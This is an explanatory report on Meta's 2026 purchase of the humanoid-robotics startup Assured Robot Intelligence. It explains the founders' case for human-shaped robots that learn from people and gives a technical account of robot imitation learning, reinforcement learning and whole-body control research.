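# Meta's purchase of Assured Robot Intelligence and the case for humanoid robots that learn from people

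## The purchase, the people and how robots are taught

Assured Robot Intelligence (ARI) was an American startup that developed artificial intelligence for humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people. Two university roboticists, Lerrel Pinto and Xiaolong Wang, led it for about a year. On 1 May 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, bought the company and moved its staff into Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the division that develops Meta's main AI models. In a short public post explaining the sale, Wang argued that the market needs a general-purpose robot, that this robot will have a human shape, that it will improve by learning directly from people, not only from people steering it by remote control, and that Meta has what the work requires. Tesla, Google and Amazon also have humanoid projects, so a good deal of money besides Meta's depends on whether such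 arguments are right.

### The deal

Bloomberg reported the news first. In Bloomberg Law's *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026), a Meta spokesperson said that the acquisition had closed that day, a Friday. Wang announced it on X the same day. Neither side disclosed the price, and both Meta and ARI's investor AIX Ventures declined to discuss it, according to index.vn's *Meta acquires Assured Robot Intelligence to advance humanoid robotics efforts*, a digest of Business Insider's reporting. In the same digest, Wang said the staff numbered about 20. Quartz's *Meta acquired a humanoid robotics AI startup* (2026) reported that they worked mainly in San Diego and New York, where the two founders held their professorships. All of them went to Meta, according to The Decoder's *Meta acquires Assured Robot Intelligence to accelerate humanoid robot push*.

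Little is known about ARI's finances. AIX, a venture firm that backs very young AI companies, provided seed money, a startup's first substantial outside investment, but TechCrunch's *Meta buys robotics startup to bolster its humanoid AI ambitions* gives no amount. Humanoid.guide's *Meta humanoid robotics push deepens with ARI AI startup deal* reports that AIX was the first institutional investor to commit when Pinto and Wang founded the company in May 2025, and Chowdhry's *Assured Robot Intelligence Joins Meta* reports that it led a group of backers. Without the purchase price or the seed amount, an outsider cannot work out what Meta paid per employee or whether the investors made money, both of which would help a lot in judging what kind of purchase this was.

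In a brief statement, Meta called ARI a company "at the frontier of robotic intelligence" whose work would help robots "understand, predict and adapt to human behaviors" in complicated surroundings. Meta later told TechCrunch that the team would bring expertise in model design, robot control, "self-learning" and whole-body humanoid control. Whole-body control means controlling the legs, torso and arms together so that the robot can move and work without falling. The team would work closely with Meta Robotics Studio, which develops humanoid hardware and software. Meta did not mention an ARI product or customer in either statement.

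Much of the press coverage was inference, some of it shaky. SiliconANGLE's *Meta acquires robot software startup Assured Robot Intelligence* (2026) pointed to a system from Wang's university group that lets a person look through a robot's cameras in a virtual-reality headset, and suggested that Meta might want people to steer humanoids with its smart glasses. That is possible, but it fits poorly with a post in which Wang asked for less dependence on remote control. Chowdhry wrote that ARI had concluded it needed infrastructure beyond what an independent startup could assemble. In the lines Chowdhry quoted, Wang said only that Meta has the key components. That is a weaker claim, and it leaves open the possibility that ARI could have bought or borrowed them. eWeek's *Meta Buys Robotics Startup ARI in Push Toward ‘Physical AGI’* (2026) inferred that Meta hopes ARI will solve whole-body control.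 This guess has some basis in Meta's statement, though Meta did not announce a goal of solving the problem.

Since the purchase, Meta has built a prototype humanoid with the Chinese company Fourier and started on a second version, people familiar with the work told The Information (*Meta Built Humanoid Prototype With Chinese Startup To Ramp Up Robotics Push*).

### The founders

Pinto, ARI's chief executive, studied at IIT Guwahati in India, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute and did postdoctoral work at Berkeley. He then joined the computer science faculty at NYU, where he runs a lab for general-purpose robotics. His career has centred on getting enough data. He first became known for having robots gather and label their own training examples, which produced what was then the world's largest robotics data set, according to MIT Technology Review's *Lerrel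 Pinto*. He told the magazine he wanted home robots that could do chores and help care for the elderly. Before ARI he co-founded Fauna Robotics, which makes small humanoids. He left in 2025, and Amazon bought the company in March 2026.

Reports differ on whether Pinto was still a professor when he sold ARI. TechCrunch wrote that he "previously taught" at NYU, while the digests of Business Insider's report say he is a professor there. The Bloustein School at Rutgers University, where he spoke in February 2026, introduced him as both an assistant professor and ARI's co-founder, so he seems to have still held both posts a few weeks before the sale.

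Wang took his doctorate at the same Carnegie Mellon institute and joined UC San Diego as an assistant professor in 2020. He has since become an associate professor, and he also worked as a researcher at the chipmaker Nvidia. He had ties to Meta before ARI, having collaborated with Facebook AI Research and held a Facebook Fellowship, according to UC San Diego's *Faculty Profiles*. Several of the papers Wang lists as selected work describe teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, often to record demonstrations. They include *Open-TeleVision*, the headset system SiliconANGLE noted, and *Bunny-VisionPro*, a system for steering two robot arms and their hands in real time. Because Wang spent years improving teleoperation, the doubts about it in his announcement deserve some weight.

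One report of the purchase names a third co-founder, Xuxin Cheng, but the evidence is thin. Meta named only Pinto and Wang, and Nick Crance, a partner at AIX, also spoke of two roboticists leading the company. Bloomberg wrote that the team "includes" the co-founders Pinto and Wang, which leaves a little room for someone else. Cheng is a plausible early member. Cheng's home page, which dates from before ARI, describes a first-year doctoral student under Wang who shared the lead authorship of *Open-TeleVision* and *Expressive Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, both from 2024. That is exactly the background ARI would have hired for, and young companies give out the title of co-founder freely, but this does not confirm that Cheng was a co-founder.

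### People or a product?

Technology companies often buy a startup mainly to employ its staff, which the industry calls an acqui-hire. Losing half of the engineers would ruin such a purchase. A buyer that wants a product instead pays for working software, contracts, a brand and perhaps patents, which would keep most of their value even if those engineers left. After an acqui-hire, the buyer usually splits the staff among its existing teams or keeps them together as a new one, the startup's name disappears, and its customers have to find another supplier.

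Most of the public information about ARI suggests that Meta bought it for its people. The company was a year old and had about 20 employees. SiliconANGLE's reporter found a one-page website with no information about the software. ARI described itself there as building AI for robots to address "critical challenges in high-value labor markets", which could mean almost any job, according to Nayar (2026) in *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company To Fast-track Humanoid Robot Development*. TechCrunch described the goal as physical labour of all types, with household chores as the example. Crance told Business Insider that the company concentrated on handling objects with high precision and dexterity. These descriptions are compatible, but a company with something to sell normally gives a more definite one. Meta also placed the staff in a research division and spoke of their expertise. Waters (2026),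 in *Meta Expands into Physical AI with Acquisition of Robotics AI Startup*, likewise concluded that the deal appeared to be aimed less at a finished product than at talent and technical skill.

Wang's reference to "deep customer engagements and real-world deployments" is evidence against this. If ARI had robots at work for paying customers, then Meta bought a business, or the beginnings of one. But a deployment can be anything from a two-week trial with three engineers standing beside the machine to a robot that works full shifts in a warehouse for a year. Wang named no customer and gave no count of robots or hours in the post as Waters quoted it. Given ARI's size and age, small trials are much more likely.

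The purchase is best described as an acqui-hire, though Meta presumably also acquired whatever models, code and recordings ARI had made. In robotics, a good collection of recordings can be valuable in itself. Humanoid.guide noted that it was unclear whether Meta would use ARI's models as research tools, as the basis of a later robot, or both. ARI published no technical account of its system, so the founders' academic papers are the best available evidence of what the team knows how to do, though they reveal little about what ARI built.

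### Wang's argument

Wang wrote that ARI had set out to achieve "physical AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people across the whole range of intellectual tasks, and the physical kind would extend this to work done with the hands and body. His reasons for selling to Meta come in an order, and they make most sense as the premises of one argument:

1. Serving the market requires training one general-purpose physical agent.
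2. That agent will be humanoid.
3. Progress in training it will come from learning directly from human experience, and not from teleoperation alone.
4. Meta has the key components for this.

From these he concluded that ARI's team should do its work inside Meta.

Wang held some premises more firmly than others and offered different support for them. He wrote that the need for a general-purpose agent "became clear" to ARI through its dealings with customers, but that evidence is private. He introduced the premise about the humanoid shape with "We believe" and gave no evidence for it. The Decoder's paraphrase blurred this difference by saying that customer projects had made it clear both that a universal agent was necessary and that humanoid designs suit the job best, when Wang had credited customers only with the first conclusion.

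Wanting a robot to do many different jobs is not enough reason to give it legs and a human shape. A machine with two good arms on a wheeled base could also do many jobs, at least where the floor is flat. The robot maker Humanoid builds both walking and wheeled machines and runs the same control system on both, as it explains in *Introducing KinetIQ*.

The premise about data can supply part of the case for the human shape. Wang said that "scaling will come from learning directly from human experience, not teleoperation alone". Scaling is the AI field's term for getting better results by enlarging the model, the computing power and the training data together. It worked for language models because the web already held a vast amount of text. If the equivalent for robots is a vast record of people using their hands, a robot with arms and hands like a person's can use that record with the least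 conversion. The case for human data and the case for a humanoid body therefore strengthen each other. That is reasonable, but it also means that if robots turn out to learn little from recordings of people, one of the better reasons for the human shape is lost.

The meaning of the sentence also depends on how strongly one reads the word "alone". Few roboticists would object to the weak reading, that recordings of people will be a helpful addition to teleoperated demonstrations. On the strong reading, recordings of people will supply most of the training data and teleoperation will shrink to a supplement. Only the strong reading gives a robotics team a pressing reason to join a company like Meta. Pinto, at least, holds something close to it. In his February talk, "Robot Data is Not Enough Data", he argued that collecting ever more teleoperated recordings is "hitting a wall", according to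 Bloustein School's *Guest Speaker Lerrel Pinto* (2026). He said such data are expensive, slow to collect and narrow, and that nobody knows which demonstrations matter most. He wanted robots to learn directly from humans. He also wanted them to have a sense of touch and to plan ahead instead of merely reacting, two demands that are missing from Wang's post. He gave the talk about eleven weeks before the sale, so the founders did not invent their doubts about teleoperation to please the buyer.

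The premise about Meta is the vaguest, since Wang did not name the components in the lines that reporters quoted. If human experience is the scarce ingredient, the advantage goes to companies that can record many people cheaply and afford to train large models on the recordings. The argument would still need evidence that Meta can do this, and do it better than the other large companies that might have bought ARI. Wang was announcing the sale of his own company, so he had little reason to discuss other buyers.

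### Teaching a robot to load a dishwasher

Judging these premises requires some knowledge of how engineers teach robots. Suppose a two-armed robot stands in a kitchen with a dirty cup on the counter and an open dishwasher. The robot has to find the cup, grip it firmly enough to hold it but gently enough not to break it, carry it to the dishwasher, turn it upside down, lower it between the prongs of the rack and let go.

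The program that does this is called a policy, and it turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Its inputs are camera images, joint angles and perhaps readings from force sensors, and its output is a set of targets for the motors. Today a policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with numbers that are adjusted during training. Engineers write it as π(a | o, g), which means that the policy assigns a probability to each possible action a, given an observation o and a goal g. The robot carries out one of the likely actions, looks again, and repeats. It has to do this fast. The balance controller in Humanoid's system runs 50 times a second, and at that rate, putting away a cup in half a minute takes 1,500 decisions.

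One way to obtain a policy is imitation learning, which trains it to reproduce recorded demonstrations. Somebody first records the cup going into the rack a few hundred times, storing what the robot sensed and how it moved at every instant. Training then adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the recorded movement at each instant; formally, it minimises the sum of −log π(a | o, g) over all the recordings. The method is simple and works well as long as the robot stays in situations like the recorded ones.

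A policy learned from demonstrations can fail when it drifts into situations they didn't cover. If it makes a real mistake, such as nudging a cup out of its grip, only once in 10,000 decisions, the chance of at least one mistake over 1,500 decisions is about 14 per cent. If the demonstrations never showed a slipping cup, the policy has no example of how to recover and may stay lost for the rest of the task. Assuming it never recovers, the robot spends an average of about 107 of its 1,500 steps off course. Doubling the length of the task raises that to about 408, nearly four times as many. These numbers are only illustrative, and demonstrations that include recoveries improve them a great deal, but they help explain why a policy can look superb in a ten-second clip and still fail to clear a whole table.

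The demonstrations usually come from teleoperation. A person wears a headset or holds a pair of controllers, the robot's arms follow the person's arms, and a computer records everything. The recordings fit the robot perfectly because they come from its own cameras and joints, but each hour of data takes an hour of a person's time and an hour of a robot's. Teleoperation also has uses unrelated to training, and public displays often rely on it. In the Associated Press photograph that accompanied Fortune's *Amazon buys Fauna Robotics, maker of the Sprout humanoid robot* (2026), Fauna's humanoid is demonstrating its dexterity in New York while somebody operates it remotely. Such a display is good evidence about the motors and hands but provides none about the policy, because a person is controlling the robot instead.

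Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy by trial and error, using a numerical reward. The engineer might award 1 point when the cup stands upside down in the rack, take away 5 points if it breaks, and leave the robot to experiment. Training makes the choices that led to high totals more likely. It maximises the expected value of the sum of γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count more than late ones. A robot trained this way can discover movements that no demonstrator would have shown it.

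Reinforcement learning on a real robot can also break a lot of cups. A robot that starts by moving at random will almost never get one into the rack, so it earns no points and has nothing to learn from. The engineer can give partial credit, for example for bringing the cup closer to the rack, but the policy may then learn to hold the cup just above the rack forever because that scores quite well. For these reasons, much reinforcement learning takes place in simulation, where no real cups break and thousands of copies of the robot can practise at once. Humanoid trains its balance controller entirely in simulation, on roughly 15,000 hours of experience, which would take a single real robot about 20 months of nonstop practice to collect.

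The two methods combine well. Imitation trains the policy until it sometimes succeeds, and reinforcement learning improves it from there. Physical Intelligence, a startup that trains models for many kinds of robots, combines them this way. Two of its researchers argued in *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast from the investor Sequoia Capital, that reinforcement learning can go beyond what imitation achieves. SiliconANGLE took Meta's mention of "self-learning" at ARI to mean training by trial and error. The term has no fixed definition, and given Pinto's history it may also refer to robots that collect and label their own data.

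So far the robot has one skill, and it would need new demonstrations to load plates or use a dishwasher with a different rack. A robot foundation model is a large model trained on varied data and meant to serve many tasks or many robots, which would reduce the need for new demonstrations for each task. Developers hope that practice with mugs, bottles and door handles will help a robot handle a cup it has never seen. ARI was trying to build such models for humanoids, and Physical Intelligence, Generalist AI and Genesis AI are working on similar ones for robots of different shapes. All of them face a shortage of training data. At AI Engineer's 2025 World's Fair conference, Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence explained that dexterous robots have no equivalent of the web as a source of training examples, and he treated finding one as a major open research question. Wang's premise about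 human experience is a proposed answer to that question.

Some of the missing knowledge can come from the web. A vision-language-action model is a robot foundation model that takes images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the dishwasher", and outputs movements. Developers commonly start from a vision-language model, which has been trained on enormous numbers of pictures and texts. It can already identify cups and describe what dishwashers are for, but it has not been trained to move an arm.

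Adding that ability takes engineering work, because such models are built to produce words, and they do so fairly slowly. One approach divides the range of each joint into small intervals and treats every interval as a word in a new vocabulary. For two arms with seven joints each, a single movement is 14 words long. At 50 movements a second, that comes to 700 words a second, far too many for a large model that produces one word at a time. Designers therefore have the model produce a short burst of movement at once. Some use flow matching, in which the network starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into a smooth motion. Others use the large model only to set roughly where the hands should go, and leave the fast corrections to a smaller policy. In Humanoid's system, an upper layer sets target poses, and the 50-times-a-second controller calculates how every joint should move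 to reach them without toppling the robot.

These models have quickly become considerably more capable. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence described a method for improving its general policies by reinforcement learning on real tasks. In March 2026, it added short-term and long-term memory so that its models could do complex jobs lasting more than ten minutes.

A policy can choose a movement without predicting its result. A world model predicts what will happen next, including the result of an action. It estimates p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ), the probability of the next observation given the current one and the action taken. With a good world model, the robot could predict the outcomes of a hundred ways of lowering the cup and choose one in which the cup does not catch on a prong. Developers can also train a policy inside the world model instead of programming a simulator by hand. Prediction errors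 accumulate, as mistakes do in imitation, and contact is especially hard to predict because a difference of a millimetre can determine whether the cup slides into place or tips over. Despite these difficulties, researchers have progressed from early world models for robot manipulation, such as *IRASim* (2024), to world models built as foundation models in their own right, such as *GreenWAM* (2026).

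The difference between a policy and a world model matters for Wang's premise about human experience. A video of somebody loading a dishwasher shows how cups, racks and hands behave, and a world model can learn from that directly. But imitation learning also needs the motor commands that would make a robot do the same, which the video does not contain. Either the developer has to estimate them from the person's movements, or the model has to become good enough at relating human hands to robot hands to fill the gap itself. Physical Intelligence's researchers looked for this second ability in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a study of how the ability to use human video in robot tasks emerges as the models grow.

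## Whole-body control: moving and working without falling

Whole-body control was the most concrete item on Meta's list of what ARI's team would bring. In the dishwasher example, the policy had only two arms to move. A humanoid doing the same job must also stay upright, and everything its arms do affects its balance. A single controller for the whole body can brace the legs before the arms move, and bend the knees and waist so the arms can reach lower and further.

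A walking controller solves only part of this. It takes a command such as "half a metre a second forward, turning left" and moves the legs accordingly, while the arms hang still or swing along. A factory arm's controller deals only with the arm, whose base is bolted to the floor and stays put however hard the arm pulls. A humanoid isn't bolted down, so its feet can push against the floor but cannot pull on it, and the robot starts to topple as soon as staying upright would require the floor to hold its heels down.

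A robot that stands still must keep its centre of mass, the average position of its mass, above the area its feet cover. The Unitree H1, a humanoid about 1.8 metres tall, weighs roughly 51.5 kg. If its centre of mass sits 10 cm behind its toes, and it lifts a 10 kg box off a shelf and holds it 60 cm in front of that point, the combined centre of mass of robot and box moves forward by 10 × 0.6 / 61.5 metres, or 9.8 cm, almost to the toes. A person would push their hips back without thinking, and the robot has to move its hips back too, preferably before it takes the weight.

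Walking makes balancing harder, because the robot spends much of its time on one foot. *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks* (2026) points out that the mass and position of a load change as a robot squats, lifts and carries. It criticises an earlier controller for running the legs separately from the arms, which left the legs unable to adapt when an arm movement shifted the load. Extra mass can also help a robot balance, as when a tail serves as a counterweight, but *Balancing of Humanoid with Object Mass* (2026) notes that researchers have done far less systematic work on how a held object affects stability.

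### From a person's movement to a robot's

Engineers used to get whole-body control from equations describing the robot's masses, joints and contacts. This approach requires an accurate model and a lot of computing while the robot moves. Wang's group trains a policy instead. *Expressive Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* (Cheng, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest form of the group's method, a system called ExBody.

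The method starts with motion capture, which records the positions of a performer's joints. Studios and laboratories have collected these recordings for decades, mostly for animation. Cheng and colleagues took 780 clips, totaling 3.7 hours, from a public collection at Carnegie Mellon University; 546 of them show walking. They chose the clips by searching the descriptions for words such as "dance" and "high five" and discarding any that mentioned things such as a suitcase, a box or stairs, so the people in the remaining clips were mostly empty-handed.

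The next step, retargeting, converts recorded human motion into motion that a robot's joints can perform. The H1 has 19 motorised joints, while some animated characters have 69. A human shoulder is a ball joint, which the H1 imitates with three motors at right angles. ExBody expresses the recorded shoulder rotation as an angle θ around an axis a and sets the three motor angles to the components of θa. For example, a turn of 0.9 radians around the axis (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) becomes 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 radians. This method is nearly right for small rotations. For an elbow or knee, ExBody keeps only the part of the rotation around the hinge and discards the rest. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that this loses information, and later work suggests that the loss matters. In *Unified Motion Retargeting for Humanoids with Learned Point Cloud Correspondence* (2026), a better conversion led to higher success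 rates for the policies trained on it.

Even a good conversion gives the robot only a series of poses, which it might not be able to follow without falling. The policy must learn to follow them and stay upright through reinforcement learning on about 4,000 simulated robots. At each step, the policy receives the joint angles and speeds, the tilt of the body, its own previous action and the pose to imitate. It outputs a target angle for every joint. A simple controller in each motor then acts like a damped spring, pulling the joint harder the further it is from the target.

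Cheng and colleagues started each simulated robot at a random point in a random clip. When they started every robot in the same default pose instead, the average attempt lasted about one seventieth as long, because the policy had learned to fall over as fast as possible. Falling ended the attempt before the penalties built up.

A simulator also provides information that a real robot cannot measure, such as its exact speed or how slippery the floor is. The group's later systems use this information to train a "teacher" policy with reinforcement learning. They then train a "student" policy to copy the teacher's actions using only a short history of the robot's own sensor readings, from which it can infer, for example, that the robot slipped on its last few steps.

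No simulator matches a real robot exactly, so engineers vary the simulated physics during training. *GMT* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) varies the floor's friction from 0.1, close to that of ice, to 2.0. The trunk gains or loses up to 3 kg, the motors are up to 20 per cent stronger or weaker, commands arrive up to 20 milliseconds late, and random shoves change the robot's speed by up to 1 metre a second. A policy that copes with all these variations has a good chance of working on the real robot, whose properties probably fall within the same ranges.

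The last step is sim-to-real transfer, which means running a policy on a real robot after training it in simulation. Engineers copy the trained network onto a small computer in the robot's body, where it typically issues new targets 50 times a second. They do not train it further on the real robot.

### What the training rewards

The main reward in this training measures how closely the robot follows the retargeted clip. A typical form is:

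r = exp(−‖q − q_ref‖² / σ²)

q is the list of the robot's joint angles at a given instant, in radians, and q_ref is the list of angles in the clip at that instant. The double bars mean the overall size of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of the squared joint errors. σ sets the tolerance. The exponential function exp turns the result into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

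With σ² = 0.25, an overall error of 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, gives a score of exp(−0.04/0.25), or 0.85. An error of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, gives exp(−1), or 0.37. Small errors in many joints add up, so if 23 joints are each off by only 0.1 radians, the overall error is 0.48 radians and the score is 0.40. Very large errors all score nearly zero, so a policy far from the clip gets almost no indication of how to improve. This is another reason to start the simulated robots in poses from the clips.

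GMT uses this form with σ² = 1. ExBody uses the unsquared error, exp(−0.7|q_ref − q|), which gives 0.87 and 0.70 for the same two errors and is therefore more forgiving of the larger one. Both systems combine this term with several others. ExBody gives joint angles a weight of 3 and travel speed a weight of 6, and subtracts points for dragging the feet, stumbling and jerky commands.

The reward formula leaves out nearly everything that makes a movement useful, because it has no terms for objects, contact forces or people. A robot that mimes lifting a jug gets full marks. With a real load, the formula can even penalize the correct movement. A robot holding a 10 kg box should lean back, but if the recorded person stood upright with empty hands, it loses points for leaning. The formula rewards balance only indirectly, because a robot that has fallen over no longer matches most clips.

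A policy may also learn an easy way to score well. In one ExBody experiment, the researchers drew the movement commands at random instead of from recordings. Whatever the command, the policy made the robot kneel immediately and mostly move its arms, even when the command was to walk.

### Four controllers from one group

In ExBody, the robot's upper body copied the clip, while its legs only had to produce the right speed, heading, tilt and height. Cheng and colleagues compared this with a version that copied the whole body. Over 10,000 simulated runs, ExBody scored 319 for following the commanded speed, against 246 for the whole-body version. More surprisingly, ExBody also did better at placing the upper body, scoring 660 against 397. The H1 lacked the strength and the joints to step exactly as people do, and trying to do so disturbed its upper body.

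They also tried adding a second network that rewarded motion resembling the recordings. This made the real robot wobble more, with an average tilt of 0.087 radians across 14 motions, compared with 0.051 for plain ExBody. Each test lasted ten seconds and measured steadiness rather than the ability to do work. The drawback of ExBody's approach was that the robot could not reproduce a particular kick or dance step.

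In *ExBody2*, Ji, Peng and colleagues (2024) had the legs imitate people too, using the Unitree G1, a smaller robot about 1.3 metres tall. They succeeded where the earlier attempt had failed partly by removing impossible clips. They trained a first policy on the full Carnegie Mellon collection of 1,919 sequences, including somersaults, measured how badly its legs followed each one, discarded the worst and continued training. If they removed too many clips, the policy couldn't handle variety, and if they removed too few, it attempted movements that no G1 could perform. In a separate test, a policy trained on 250 hand-picked actions followed the full collection more closely than one trained on all of it, with an average joint error of 0.115 radians against 0.129. This suggests that adding more recordings of people does not always improve a robot, though the data sets were small.

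On the real G1, ExBody2's average joint error was 0.107 radians, 27 per cent lower than the 0.147 of the whole-body version of ExBody. The original ExBody's error was about twice ExBody2's, at 0.218, but it was not designed to copy leg movements, so that comparison overstates the improvement. For the upper body alone, the error fell modestly, from 0.122 with the original ExBody to 0.109 with ExBody2. ExBody2 also needed separately tuned policies for its most precise dancing or kung fu, and Ji and colleagues had no smooth way to switch between them.

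Both systems picked up the habits of the people in the recordings, who mostly walked about and seldom bent at the hips, as a robot must to pick things up off the floor. *AMO* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) took arm movements from recordings but chose the torso's angle and height at random. For each combination, an optimisation program calculated leg and waist angles that would hold the posture. The program explicitly accounts for balance by penalising ‖c − c_ref‖², the squared distance between the robot's centre of mass c and the stable position c_ref. A small network learned to reproduce these angles quickly, and reinforcement learning trained the robot to follow them with its legs and waist.

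AMO's G1 could bend forward 1.57 radians, which brings the upper body level with the ground, while ExBody2 reached 0.46. The waist motor alone allows 0.52, so the rest came from the legs. Li and colleagues then steered the robot with a headset to record 50 demonstrations of each of two jobs, and trained an imitation policy on them. In ten trials per stage, the robot picked up a paper bag 8 times, carried it 8 times and put it down 9 times. They called this nearly perfect, but if the rates multiply, the robot completes the whole job about 58 per cent of the time. AMO also controls the arms without taking the body's balance into account, so the robot cannot throw out an arm to regain its balance, as a person would.

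GMT addressed ExBody2's need for separate policies by training a single policy on 8,925 clips, totalling 33 hours of motion. Training made more frequent use of the clips that the policy performed badly, and the network blended the outputs of several smaller networks that came to specialise in different movements. The policy also received the next two seconds of the clip as input. Chen and colleagues retrained ExBody2 on the same clips for comparison. GMT's joint error was 0.083 radians against ExBody2's 0.093 on one test collection, and 0.098 against 0.138 on another.

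In tests by Chen and colleagues, the preview seemed to matter about as much as the sampling and blending, which they presented as their main innovations. On the first collection, removing both innovations raised the average position error from 42.1 to 44.3 mm, while removing the preview raised it to 46.0 mm. On the second, the two changes worsened performance by similar amounts. All these comparisons were in simulation. On the real G1, the evidence consists of demonstrations of kicking, dancing and crouched walking. GMT could not get up after a fall, and its designers did not train it for slopes or stairs.

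Wang and Xuxin Cheng, the possible third co-founder, are authors of all four papers, while Pinto is an author of none. So if Meta bought ARI for its people, ARI's claim to whole-body expertise rests largely on Wang's side of the company. Meta already knew this work, since *AMO* acknowledges gifts from Amazon, Qualcomm and Meta that helped pay for it.

### How the field has moved

In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia scaled up the same basic method. They used 611 hours of motion, more than 18 times as much as GMT, and trained for a week on 128 graphics processors. In simulation, SONIC completed 98.5 per cent of clips showing kinds of movement absent from its training. BeyondMimic, a strong rival, completed 82 per cent after being retrained on a smaller collection. SONIC also beat GMT, which had likewise learned from less data. On a real G1, SONIC completed 123 of 124 motions.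 Tracking was weakest at the feet, where the average error was 54 mm, compared with 29 mm in simulation.

An independent comparison supports the view that size mattered. In *Gated Residual Body-Hand Coordination for Whole-Body Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026), Nvidia's released model completed 98.4 per cent of 8,802 unfamiliar motions, while a version trained on about 40 hours of motion with a twentieth of the computing completed 90 per cent. Qi, Chen and colleagues have since used 2 billion frames of motion, about 20 times SONIC's total, in *Humanoid Generative Pre-Training for Zero-Shot Motion Tracking* (2026).

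The computing needed for training then fell sharply. In October 2026, *SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) trained a tracker with a world model of the robot's own body. This kind of model lets a computer calculate directly how a small change in each command would alter the reward, instead of finding out by trial and error. After three hours on one processor, SuperMimic failed on 25 of 129,514 motions, against 179 for SONIC. After 9.8 hours on two processors, it failed on none. The test motions seem to come from the same collection that both systems trained on, so these results measure mastery of familiar movements more than the ability to handle new ones. The training still took remarkably little computing. *SONIC-K1* (2026) also used one processor to adapt Nvidia's method to a different, small humanoid, and completed 97.4 per cent of 1,985 unfamiliar clips.

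Few humanoid robots could follow recorded movements when Cheng and colleagues published ExBody. By the autumn of 2026, a competent laboratory could train a better controller for this in an afternoon. That skill alone will not give Meta much of an advantage, so ARI's value must depend more on what these controllers do badly, such as handling loads and contact.

Robots are much less reliable at that work. When Luo and colleagues connected SONIC to a vision-language-action model, the robot put a drill in a box and carried the box to a shelf in 7 of 10 attempts. In 6 of 10 attempts, it pressed a bin's pedal with one foot and threw away a drinks can. *HULK* (2026) deals with heavy loads. One teacher policy learns to move the arms while forces pull at the wrists, another learns to walk while hugging large objects, and a single student policy combines both skills. During training, a mathematical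 model predicts how the load will alter the robot's balance, so that the policy can prepare for the weight instead of reacting to it. The teacher for wrist forces withstood pushes of up to 130 newtons to the torso, roughly the weight of 13 kg.

### A full pan and a child

Suppose a humanoid has to carry a pan of hot soup from the stove to the table, past a four-year-old. The pan is 24 cm wide, the soup is 10 cm deep and the rim is 2 cm above the soup. The full pan weighs about 6 kg. If an H1 holds it 40 cm in front of the robot's centre of mass, the combined centre of mass of robot and pan is about 4 cm further forward, which is manageable.

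Keeping the soup in the pan is harder. Even without sloshing, the soup spills when the pan tilts about 9 degrees. ExBody2's average upper-body error on the real robot was about 6 degrees per joint, and the pan is at the end of a chain of several joints, so their errors can add up. Soup in a pan this size also sloshes about 1.9 times a second. A robot using AMO's gait puts a foot down about twice a second, so each step would add to the wave. Trackers' success rates are a poor measure of this. SONIC's test counts a motion as a failure only if the height of the hips, a hand or a foot is wrong by more than 25 cm, so a robot that let the pan sink by 20 cm would pass.

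The tracking policies in SONIC and in the four systems from Wang's group cannot respond to the child before a collision, because they receive readings from the robot's joints and motion sensors but no images. Another program has to detect the child in the camera images and send the controller a new command. Even a command to stop is difficult to carry out. A factory arm can stop by locking its brakes, but a humanoid that freezes in mid-stride may fall over with the soup. It needs to take a step or two first, which also requires whole-body control.

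If a 15 kg child runs into the robot at 2 metres a second and stops in a fifth of a second, the average force is 150 newtons. That is somewhat more than *HULK*'s teacher withstood, and the child would probably hit the legs instead of the torso. *Compliant GMT* (2026) warns that training makes general trackers stiff, which leads to unsafe behaviour when something disturbs them, and adds a second network that lets the body give way. But if the arms give way, the pan tips. The robot should hold the pan level while yielding at the hips and stepping back, and a reward for matching recorded joint angles does not specify that combination.

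Finally, the robot has to succeed almost every time. SONIC failed in 1 of 124 real motions. At three trips a day, the same rate would mean about nine failures a year. One failure is too few for a precise estimate, and none of the motions involved carrying hot soup near a running child. Luo and colleagues also list the lack of a formal treatment of safety as a limitation of SONIC. For now, such a robot should leave the pan on the stove unless the child is out of reach.

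## Whether the robot must be general-purpose and human-shaped

Wang's argument for the sale starts from the premise that the market needs a general-purpose robot. Roboticists use "general-purpose" for several abilities. Robots already have some of these to a useful extent but barely have others, so it matters which ones customers would pay for.

### Degrees of generality

Suppose a robot has learned to put one kind of mug into one dishwasher. It could become more general by handling new objects, such as wine glasses, or by working in new rooms, where the light, the clutter and the height of the counter differ. It could also do tasks nobody had shown it, such as wiping the counter. Or its policy could work on a new robot with different arms and cameras. A policy can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it might load any cup in any kitchen but be unable to do any other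 task.

Roboticists call a policy zero-shot if it works in a new setting without new demonstrations. A customer could use a robot with such a policy out of the box, rather than first having it trained in their own kitchen.

A new task is hard to define because most chores recombine a few familiar movements. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated benchmark with 365 household tasks and 2,500 kitchens. Of these tasks, 65 are single skills, such as opening a drawer, and the other 300 combine skills. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes a standard test that uses 50 of the tasks: 18 single skills, 16 that chain two to fifteen subtasks in patterns that appear in the training demonstrations, and 16 of about the same length whose patterns do not appear there. A high score on the last 16 would show that a robot can recombine what it knows, but not that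 it could learn something unfamiliar, such as sewing.

Physical AGI, which Wang gave as ARI's original mission, is a much stronger idea. A robot that had it could do any physical job a person can, including jobs nobody thought of while training it, and could presumably learn them about as fast as a new employee. A robot that could tidy any home, whatever objects were in it, might still be unable to change a tyre or bandage a knee. But physical AGI would not require a policy that works on many robots, since people manage with one body each.

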